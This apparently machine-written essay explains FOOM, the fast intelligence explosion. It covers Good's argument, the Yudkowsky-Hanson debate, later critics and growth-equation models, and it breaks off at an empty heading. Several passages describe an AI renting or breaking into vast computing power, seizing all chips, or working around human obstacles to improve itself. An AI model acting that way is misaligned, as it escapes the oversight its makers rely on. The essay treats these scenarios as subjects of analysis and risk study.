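# FOOM: the fast intelligence explosion and whether capability can outrun wisdom

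## What FOOM means and what the question about wisdom is

FOOM is an informal name for an intelligence explosion so fast that people have little time to react while it happens. An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that happens because AI systems do the work of improving AI. The word is not an acronym. It may imitate the sound of a substance suddenly swelling to a huge volume, according to AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk. The word became popular mostly through a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist.

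The idea is older than the word FOOM, but for a long time few academics took it up. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, regretted that most of the discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and independent workshops. By 2026, ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had a workshop on self-improving AI on its programme, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Many researchers still reject the idea of an intelligence explosion outright.

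The worry is about judgment as well as speed. A society or a machine can become able to do far more without getting any better at judging what to do. A process that multiplied the ability to act within months might leave judgment roughly unchanged.

### Terms that overlap

People have used the vocabulary here at different times and with shifting meanings, so it helps to fix it.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. The loop may be partial, slow or short-lived. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term just as broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, either suddenly (a hard takeoff) or gradually (a soft takeoff).

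"Singularity" is the loosest of these terms. Chalmers finds three senses: ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, an intelligence explosion through machines designing better machines, and, most strictly, speed and intelligence going to infinity. The novelist and computer scientist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, meant a point at which "our models must be discarded". A simple calculation shows how the strict sense could arise. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, and Forethought is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. Such a curve may still fit the period of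 rapid growth before some limit slows it.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) arranges the main terms in a chain, with recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process and the singularity as the end state. That is one way events could go. An imaginary company with a thousand engineers and one capable AI model shows how the links come apart. Its future might take any of these courses:

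- The model helps with the code, and its successor arrives after ten months of work where the last one took twelve. The successor saves another two weeks, the one after that a few days, and then the savings stop. This is recursive self-improvement with no intelligence explosion.
- Every generation speeds up the work by more than the last one did, and over twenty years AI progress reaches fifty times its old pace. Parliaments sit and courts rule in the meantime. This is an intelligence explosion with a soft takeoff, so it isn't FOOM.
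- The same acceleration takes six weeks and then hits the limits of the company's chips. This is FOOM, but no quantity has gone to infinity, so it is not a singularity in the strict sense.
- The engineers, with no help from AI, find a training method that carries a model from human level to far beyond it in days. This is a hard takeoff without recursive self-improvement.
- The model never gets smarter than a person, but it becomes cheap enough to copy by the billion, and the world economy starts doubling every few months. People would call that a singularity in the loose sense, and no intelligence explosion has taken place.

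The last two courses have serious proponents. AISafety.info reports that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvement by human researchers may produce large enough leaps before any self-improving loop begins. The fast-growing economy comes from Hanson, who modelled a world of scanned and copied human brains. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) distinguishes that model from an intelligence explosion because nothing in it is smarter than an existing human.

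FOOM as defined here always includes an intelligence explosion, and an intelligence explosion always includes recursive self-improvement. The reverse doesn't hold, so news that AI wrote the code for a new AI system establishes recursive self-improvement, but not an intelligence explosion or FOOM. Many writers also use FOOM as a synonym for hard takeoff, which obscures the possibility of a hard takeoff produced entirely by human engineers. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), self-improvement becomes self-amplifying when gains in research ability reproduce from one development cycle to the next faster than the remaining problems get harder. On that account, no particular level of intelligence marks the threshold.

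### Good's argument, step by step

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion takes up a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Spelled out, with one step that Chalmers supplied, it runs:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
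2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than any person can.
4. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, then it lies within the reach of human design, and a better designer could make something better than it.
5. The same holds for the new machine, and for its successor, and so on. The result is an intelligence explosion.
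6. Human intelligence falls far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make (provided, Good added, that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it).

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it depends on an assumption that enters at step 5. Step 4 compares the machine with its human designers, whom it surpasses by definition. From step 5 onward, each machine has to design one smarter than itself, which the definition doesn't guarantee. The argument therefore needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

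It could be false in several ways. Intelligence might have a ceiling, greater intelligence might not come with greater design skill, or returns might diminish. Chalmers gives an example of diminishing returns in which a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that endless sequence designs a better one, as Good described, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

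Chalmers points out that the argument works even if the thesis holds only for a single class of systems and for, say, a hundred steps, so long as a hundred steps are enough to reach superintelligence. That seems a fair repair. It also makes the question an empirical one about how much progress AI research produces, which no definition of "ultraintelligent" will settle.

The argument also assumes the existence of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good thought would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. And the six steps don't specify how long a step takes. To conclude "soon after", Chalmers has to add the premise that the machines will run on hardware much faster than human brains, and even then he claims only "within decades". So a reader could accept all of Good's reasoning and still not believe in FOOM.

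### A loop that runs through many parts

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the "self" in self-improvement means only that the process feeds back into itself. This doesn't require a machine to design another machine, as Good described, or a single program to rewrite its own source code, as in the popular picture. The paper lists three routes. AI systems can produce better code and designs for their successors, including chips and factories. Improvement can also come through data. Or many AI agents can divide the labour and specialise, much as human societies did.

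Suppose an engineer at the imaginary company picks a target, and AI agents propose changes to the training software. Automated tests reject most of the proposals. A data centre trains a new model with the remaining changes, and if people decide the model is fit for use, it replaces the old agents. The company is now better at making AI, even though no program has edited itself, and it will start the next round with that improvement.

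Even the scenarios that sound most like a lone machine can involve a group. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book that describes the typical sudden explosion as the work of a single AI system and a small supporting team. Yudkowsky, who takes such explosions far more seriously than Hanson does, writes of "agencies" to include well-coordinated groups.

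This loose vocabulary causes confusion, however. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, shows that researchers use "self-improvement" for a model that revises its own answer, a model that trains on data it generated, an agent that rewrites its own code, and a system that carries out AI research on its own. Revising an answer may improve it, but the model stays the same. By Yudkowsky's early definition, a change counts as recursive self-improvement only if it expands the system's capacity to improve, not just its skill at some task. The company meets this test if its new model is better at proposing changes to training software, but not if the model is only better at chess.

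When the loop includes people and buildings, they also affect its generation time, which is the time one trip around the loop takes. If the company's engineers need a week to approve a new model, each trip takes at least a week, however quickly the agents write code. Removing the engineers would speed up the loop, but it would also remove the people who could reject a model.

### Capability and wisdom

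Capability is what a system or a society can do, whatever the aim. Wisdom is the ability to judge which aims are worth pursuing, to foresee consequences and to hold back when needed. People and institutions can have wisdom, and perhaps AI systems can too.

Farming is a case where capability came before wisdom. In his 2008 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky described how people worked out that sowing seeds makes plants grow, saw that this would help them six months later, and told their friends and children. In some regions, well-nourished hunter-gatherers gave way to perhaps a hundred times as many badly nourished farmers (a rough figure he gave in passing), whose surpluses then attracted tax collectors. The first farmers looked ahead only as far as the next harvest. Nobody considered whether a much larger and hungrier population was worth having, and no institution existed that could have stopped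 the change. The surpluses also supported cities and writing, so things may have come right in the end, but farming societies had thousands of years to adjust.

Enrico Fermi ran the first human-made nuclear chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. As Yudkowsky tells it, Fermi had already calculated at which layer of uranium bricks the reaction could sustain itself. He had a neutron-absorbing rod drawn out in small steps, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until it was shut down twenty-eight minutes later. It grew this slowly because uranium releases a small fraction of its neutrons late. If the neutrons released at once had produced the same surplus on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood this difference, unlike somebody stacking bricks out of curiosity. Still, he showed only two parts of wisdom that afternoon, foresight and restraint.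 He could not use his knowledge of neutrons to decide whether anyone should build the bomb to which the work was leading, because that was a question about aims.

The question about wisdom is whether it would grow along with intelligence in an intelligence explosion. In Chalmers's version of the argument, some capacity has to amplify itself, such as skill at programming. Any other capacity explodes only if it correlates with that one, and he names wisdom as something that might correlate poorly with intelligence. Hanson made a related point in 2008 when he doubted that a system able to alter itself would have "the wisdom to usefully make such changes". He meant something narrower, close to engineering judgment. A shortage of that kind of judgment would slow the explosion down, but a shortage of judgment about aims need not.

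### Run away, keep up, direct

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes when AI is used to improve AI. The process could fizzle, with reinvested intelligence bringing ever smaller gains. It could produce a "combustion" that gradually raises economic growth, or it could become a runaway intelligence explosion. The outcome depends on how much each improvement in AI helps produce further ones, and on how long each round takes.

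The question about wisdom is whether human judgment can keep up with AI capability. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers AI that drives a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a related worry about a gap between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. They admit that neither side of the gap has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin. The gap also concerns control, which differs from wisdom because people can fully control a process and still direct it foolishly.

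One question is who or what directs the result. Yudkowsky notes that uranium bricks do not try to push the control rod back out. An AI system pursuing an aim, however, might well work around an obstacle. He holds that a hard takeoff could be good or bad, depending on the system's goals, so much depends on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Alignment would still leave open whose intentions count, and possibly nobody's do. Vinge thought competition alone would keep the work going even if every government understood the threat and feared it.

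## The dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson over a sudden, local jump

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about whether one project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world in an intelligence explosion or the gains would spread as fast as they arose. The answer partly determines who would direct the explosion. With one project far ahead, a few people and their machine would make the important decisions, whereas many companies, courts and governments would have some say if the gains spread. The long exchange took place on the blog Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008. Yudkowsky's posts are now on LessWrong, a discussion forum.

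Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. Hanson also thought history gave reason to watch for a transition, lasting several years, to world growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. But he doubted that a single AI system would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

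### Improving the improver

Yudkowsky starts by distinguishing between improving a product and improving the process that makes the improvements. For nearly all of history, he argues, products accumulated while the process stayed roughly the same. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not change how natural selection works, though a few of its other products did, mainly sexual reproduction. People invented writing and science, which helped them think, but they still had the same kind of brain as the first farmers.

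A good enough AI programmer would break that pattern. Yudkowsky imagines asking one to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming job, except that the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm. It can install the new one in itself and start the next job with a better memory.

Yudkowsky compared an AI improving itself to reinvesting interest. Someone who owns a bond that pays $10 a year and spends the money has received $30 after three years and $40 after four, but someone who buys more bonds with each payment gets exponential growth. Human knowledge already grows roughly exponentially while our brains stay the same, so if that knowledge also improved our brains, he expected either much faster growth or a quick stall. Steady growth at a manageable pace would require diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength. One of his examples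 of a stall was a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. It can optimise its own code once and run perhaps 50% faster, but it never improves again. Another was Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980 that could revise its own rules of thumb. It made a few useful revisions and then stopped making progress.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calls the crucial quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking power an AI gains by using what it has to get better algorithms, or faster or more processors. In what Yudkowsky calls a fizzle, an AI that invests an amount of work w might gain only log(w), and then log(w + log(w)) when it reinvests the gain. If w is 1,000, the gain rises only from about 6.908 to about 6.915. Yudkowsky needed evidence that real minds get better returns than this.

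### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky pointed to the fossil record. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. So the blind process of mutation and selection kept producing large gains in mental ability right up to the human level, with no sign that each gain was much harder to achieve than the last. Yudkowsky concluded that researchers who kept getting smarter ought to do far better. He also saw no reason for the difficulty to rise steeply just above the human level, given that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

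An obvious worry is that Earth was lucky. Intelligence might be extremely hard to evolve, and nobody is around to notice on the planets where it failed to. Yudkowsky answers with a puzzle about lockpickers, which builds on earlier work by Hanson. Many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks. Some of the locks take ten hours on average and others take a hundred, so nearly all the lockpickers fail. The few who succeed will have spent about as long, on average, on the hundred-hour locks as on the ten-hour locks, and their five successes will be scattered across the whole five hours. By the same reasoning, the extremely improbable steps in evolution should lie far apart in Earth's history, so one is unlikely to have occurred in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans.

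This seems a good answer, but it concerns how hard minds were for evolution to produce. Yudkowsky grants that the difficulties for human engineers, and for AI engineers, will almost certainly follow different curves.

To explain why a single project should win, Yudkowsky returned to the comparison with apes. Human ancestors left chimpanzees further behind because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. Countries, however, can copy one another. In his example, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to resemble species more than countries. The AI systems of the time had such different designs that it was easier to have a program relearn something from raw data than to transplant what another program had learned. Leading teams might also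 keep their methods secret. The leader could then use a seven-day head start to become unbeatable.

A sudden gain in computing power could have the same effect. Yudkowsky describes an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements to itself. It then rents, or breaks into, vastly more machines. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, he argues, the fifty years would become five, and every later improvement would run on the larger pool of machines. He thought a takeoff over two years would support his argument just as well as one within a week.

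### Hanson's economy of small improvements

Hanson began with the history of economic growth, which by his count had jumped to a faster mode only a few times, with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about ten thousand years ago and industry about two hundred years ago. If the pattern held, the economy might double every week to month in the next mode, though he gave the pattern a one-in-four to one-in-two chance of failing. More important for the dispute, he argued that the gains had spread more and more equally over the last three jumps, because people had become better at copying one another's innovations.

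Hanson also asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that improves a set of tools, uses them to improve the tools again, and keeps everything secret until it can suddenly dominate most industries. An investor would need some reason to believe this could work, and the nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who set out a plan in 1962 for computer tools that would help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

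Hanson thought minds are like cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because many details of the city fit together, and no theory of cities would let a planner design a vastly better one from scratch. Lenat had drawn a similar lesson from his program Eurisko. He decided that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and went on to build Cyc, a huge store of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Hanson took this lesson seriously. If ability consists mostly of accumulated content, and firms share content under common standards, then a clever new design won't put one team far ahead of the others.

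Hanson also calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million, or six orders of magnitude. He thought this was far too little, since he reckoned that an insignificant AI would need to grow by about twenty orders of magnitude to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that, from the point where its self-improvement took off, the AI might need only two to six orders of magnitude to reach molecular nanotechnology, which it could use to get the rest. On Yudkowsky's figures, Hanson's twenty insights would have been enough, so much of their disagreement was about how much an AI would have to improve before nobody could stop it.

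### Where the arguments met

Hanson tried to test the idea that changes to the improver matter most by checking whether the great accelerations of the past coincided with such changes. He listed five dramatic events in the early fossil record and found that perhaps two fitted. Farming didn't fit, since few early farmers could write and what they wrote did little to improve their crops. Yudkowsky objected that population and output are poor measures of how well a process improves things. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy may replace the old kind and leave fewer wolves overall. That is true, but it leaves less evidence for testing his theory, and Hanson said he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data.

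Yudkowsky complained that anyone can choose a set of past events and extend the trend. Hanson chose farming and industry, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips. None of those trends included a change in the minds doing the work. Hanson still held his view when he returned to the dispute in 2013. He called the historical record a useful but weak guide, and argued that economists had at least tested their concepts on real cases, whereas Yudkowsky had made up new ones for an event nobody had seen.

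Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less about chimpanzees than it seemed. Hanson accepted that humans had left chimpanzees behind, and he gave the same reason as Yudkowsky, that useful genes don't cross from one species to another. But he pointed out that ideas do cross between humans. The question, which people can check, was therefore whether AI projects would be closed to one another, like species, or open, like trading countries.

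### How the two forecasts have fared

So far AI projects look more like countries. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, close enough in capability that the lead shifts among them. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. Nearly all of these models are based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Yudkowsky conceded in 2013 that AI designs might become less varied in this way, and that this would make sharing easier.

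Yudkowsky did better than Hanson on generality. He argued in 2008 that a system could not match humans at a job like biology research unless it could also learn many other jobs. Today one model writes software, proves theorems and drafts letters. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and he had put some hope in Cyc. Large models learn from raw text and owe little to Cyc. But Hanson also said in the same exchange that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humanity already knows, and large models do inherit much of it because they are trained on much of the internet.

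Neither man foresaw the method that led to current AI. Hanson expected emulations of scanned human brains to come first. Yudkowsky mocked the plan of buying a computer as powerful as the brain and running the best available neural networks on it, which is fairly close to what worked. Hanson was more accurate in 2011, when he remarked that most successes in AI come when cheaper hardware lets people run old methods more vigorously.

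Yudkowsky also wrote down what his theory ruled out, which makes it easier to judge. It would count somewhat against him if programmers smoothly improved an AI to average human ability. His theory ruled out their then improving it smoothly past very smart humans without an intelligence explosion. AI systems now outperform experts in several fields, and they reached that level over years of development that relied on people, chip factories and many other tools. His prediction seems to have failed, though it may be too early to be sure, since AI is doing a growing share of AI research and the process he had in mind may only be starting.

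For the same reason, today's close race is weaker evidence for Hanson than it appears. A three-month lead is small at the present pace, but if AI progress ran fifty times faster, three months would contain more than twelve years of progress at today's rate. Followers could then stay close only if copying also sped up, which it might if AI systems did the copying.

### Later critics

Vinding takes Hanson's side in *When Machines Improve Machines*, using an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs its chips on computers that contain its earlier chips, so each generation helps to design the next. This loop has run for decades, yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger. Yudkowsky's distinction lets him answer that the engineers in this loop kept the same brains throughout. That answer gets stronger as AI takes over more of the engineers' work.

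Both sides have also cited AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself Go and surpassed everything people knew about the game in about a day. Yudkowsky took this as evidence of how quickly a machine can move beyond human knowledge. Vinding points to its chess results against Stockfish, an existing chess program, in which AlphaZero won 28 games out of 100 and drew the other 72. Its lead over the previous machine was modest, and a local takeoff requires a large lead over other machines.

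The engineer Jacob Cannell makes a different objection in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, written in the GPT-4 era. He estimates that training a human-level system takes between 10^24 and 10^26 arithmetic operations. He assumes that every round of self-improvement needs a new training run, and that each step up in ability takes ten times as much computation as the one before. At the time, all the high-end AI chips in the world could perform about 10^26 operations a day. In a week, an AI that seized them all would fall just short of a single step on the higher estimate and might manage three on the lower.

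His chip count is long out of date, but his assumption that each improvement needs a full training run is more doubtful. An AI could also write itself better tools or find a way to run faster on the same chips. Yudkowsky had noted in 2013 that an AI in a hurry would prefer quick returns. An improvement of 0.1% every hour, if it could keep compounding, would multiply to more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than the gain from a year-long project that yields a hundredfold improvement.

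Cannell doesn't expect a hidden trick of that size in software either. Separate animal lineages evolved similar solutions for building a brain, and researchers have since arrived at much the same ones, so he thinks there is unlikely to be an undiscovered design that is many orders of magnitude better. He grants that the human brain is not perfectly optimised for intelligence, and concludes that a fast FOOM is possible but improbable.

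Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a position between the two in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is excellent at it, and will already have sped up economic growth. He therefore expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At 3% growth, doubling takes more than twenty years, so even this "slow" takeoff would be unlike anything in modern history. Christiano also questioned whether the gap between chimpanzees and humans shows that a small change to a mind produces a sudden leap in ability. Natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for their skill with technology, so their lack of it doesn't show this. AI companies try to make every model useful, so the weaker ones should be useful too.

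In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the strongest recent case against the idea of a lone superintelligence. They argue that earlier intelligence explosions came from new ways for minds to work together, not from better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing and bureaucracy produced systems that did more than anyone in them understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, kept grain accounts without knowing their part in the wider economy. The three authors expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, in shifting combinations.

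Part of their evidence comes from single models. In an earlier study, they and their colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The written reasoning often read like a conversation in which different points of view questioned and corrected one another. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, accuracy on hard problems changed with it, which suggests that the conversation contributes to the accuracy. Models also shift towards this pattern when training rewards them only for right answers.

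Yudkowsky mocked this kind of view in 2008, writing that if several minds arguing were more efficient than one, evolution would have given humans four chimpanzee heads. The finding about reasoning models counts against the joke but gives Hanson little support, because the debate happens inside one model, and the company that owns that model could still pull ahead of the others.

A plural explosion could also be fast. Evans and colleagues want institutions in which AI systems check one another, so that a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software. Such checks work only if no project outgrows them before anyone notices. Near the end of his exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson remarked that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years may be difficult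 but is hardly unheard of.

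## The feedback loop as an equation

Yudkowsky and Hanson could not settle whether reinvested intelligence brings growing or shrinking gains. Economists have since put the question into an equation in which the answer depends mainly on two numbers. The equation describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which in turn produces better AI.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimated how much research labour AI could supply. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model writes about half a million tokens on a research task that would take a person eight hours. If AI systems matched expert researchers and needed no more computing power than today's, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the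 thousands that leading companies employ.

A workforce of that size would presumably speed up AI research at first. The research will keep speeding up only if the workforce grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding further improvements.

### From research labour to a growth exponent

Most models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

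dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, which researchers usually measure as efficiency. If this year's methods match last year's performance with a third of the computing power, A has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ describes how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 41% faster, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers add the same absolute amount to A every year, so A's percentage growth slows. If β is higher, the absolute amount also shrinks.

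With a fixed number of human researchers, A grows at a percentage rate of δ·L^λ·A^(−β), which falls as A rises if β is above zero. This matches experience in other industries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that steady progress has needed ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Full automation changes what L stands for. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power C multiplied by the efficiency of the software, or L = C·A. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the equation gives:

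dA/dt = δ · (C·A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips stays fixed, δ·C^λ is a constant, k, and the whole loop reduces to:

dA/dt = k · A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

The growth exponent p measures how strongly the present level of AI feeds its own growth. Its value depends heavily on the step L = C·A, in which research labour L is proportional to A. If λ is 1 and β is 0.7, p is 1.3 and growth accelerates. But if research labour grew only with the square root of A, because better software helped with research less than the equation assumes, λ's contribution to p would halve, p would fall to 0.8, and growth would fade.

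### Two quantities called r

The exponent p is above 1 when λ is greater than β, in other words when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research effort. Since λ equals β·r, the exponent can also be written as:

p = 1 + β · (r − 1)

So p and r cross 1 together, but they are different quantities. If r is 1.5 and β is 0.5, p is 1.25. If r is 1.5 and β is 2, p is 2. We can tell from r alone whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly.

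Notation varies between papers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for the exponent, which is p here, while Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio λ/β. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses γ for the exponent and r for the ratio. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues write the exponent as 1 + ε. If β is exactly 1, p and r are equal, and the estimates of β that Chan and colleagues use average 1.01, so someone who confuses the two quantities may get a plausible answer and never notice the mistake.

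### What different exponents do to growth

The growth rate of A, written g, is dA/dt divided by A, which equals k·A^(p−1). Differentiating it gives dg/dt = (p−1)·g², and the solution is:

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (p−1) · g₀ · t)

Suppose the starting rate g₀ is 1 per year. If that rate held, A would double about every eight months. The table shows what happens with three exponents.

| Exponent p | Growth rate after 1 year | After 1.8 years | After 2 years | Size of A after 1.8 years |
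|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 3.6 times the start |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 times the start |
| 1.5 | 2 | 10 | no finite value | 100 times the start |

With p at 0.5, AI keeps improving itself forever, but its growth rate halves in the first two years. With p at 1, growth is exponential. With p at 1.5, the growth rate doubles after a year, again after six months, and again after three. After 1.8 years it is ten times its starting value, and at two years the denominator reaches zero and the model breaks down. This is called singular growth, and something the equation leaves out must limit it before then.

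For any p above 1, growth is ten times as fast as at the start when nine-tenths of the time to the breakdown has passed. Halfway there, it is only twice as fast, which people might well attribute to normal variation from year to year.

Ord points out that growth can accelerate without being singular. If dA/dt were A·log(A), the growth rate would grow exponentially, but A would not reach infinity at any finite date. From the same starting rate of 1 per year, the tenfold speed-up would take 2.3 years instead of 1.8. People living through the first two years would have trouble telling the two curves apart. Ord considers singular growth harder to achieve than the standard equation suggests, partly because the generation time would have to shrink towards zero.

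### Estimating r from the history of AI research

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate the ratio r = λ/β from a period of steady progress. When A grows at a constant rate, the labour and difficulty terms cancel out, so λ times the growth rate of research input equals β times the growth rate of A. This makes r the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research input, or the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once.

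Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, made such estimates for the research group Epoch AI. They measured research input by counting papers in OpenAlex, an open index of academic work, and took the rate of software progress from earlier studies. Then they used Bayesian statistics to find which values of r fitted. Their central estimates for three subfields lie between about 1.2 and 1.9:

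- For language models, the central estimate is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21.
- For computer vision, it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09.
- For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, the interval is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71.

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and Ho and Whitfill don't trust their data much. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, rely on "residual connections", a technique that owes a lot to computer vision. The earlier studies also gave only one average rate of progress for each subfield, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that progress was constant.

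Another measure of research input uses OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year and computing spending at 1.3, while software efficiency grew at about 1.1. If computing power counts for two-thirds of the research input, r is about 0.96. This measure leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outsiders, which is the opposite fault from a broad count of papers. Research input at universities probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

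Other errors could bias estimates of r in either direction. Chan and colleagues note that computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some gains credited to better software may have depended on more chips, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make them too low.

A larger problem is that the equation for full automation has no term for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if AI researchers multiply while the computing power for their experiments stays fixed, a common assumption about how the two combine would divide every estimate of r by three. The figure for language models would drop from 1.89 to 0.63, and the feedback loop would slow down.

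### The tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues calculated what Ho and Whitfill's central estimates would imply if nothing else slowed progress. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r and p are both about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

A tenfold speed-up needs about 8.5 doublings of software efficiency, which Chan and colleagues rounded up to nine. They assumed the first would take 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast better software reduces the compute needed for training. The second then takes 3.4 months, and the ninth takes about 16 days. After all nine, which take about 17 months, software is 512 times as efficient as at the start. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

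If the series continued forever, it would reach infinity after 19 months. Li and colleagues asked how uncertain such a date would be if progress came in separate discoveries, each doubling A after a random wait. The average date stays at 19 months, but the middle 90% of possible dates runs from just under 10 months to about 32, even for a forecaster who knows λ and β exactly. In this version, anyone who needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time must start while A still takes at least 5.6 months to double. The calculation by Chan and colleagues starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which would be too late to begin preparing.

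The value of λ behind these figures is suspect, though. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. They hope the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either of its parts. But a reliable ratio isn't enough, because the time to a tenfold speed-up depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays at 1.39 and λ is 1, the highest value in Ord's version of the equation, β is about 0.72 and p falls to 1.28. The tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so the uncertainty about whether r is above 1 seems more serious.

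Jones's equation was meant for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues apply it to a workforce that grows 512-fold in a year and a half, and they warn that it may not hold for growth that fast.

### A growing workforce or growing intelligence

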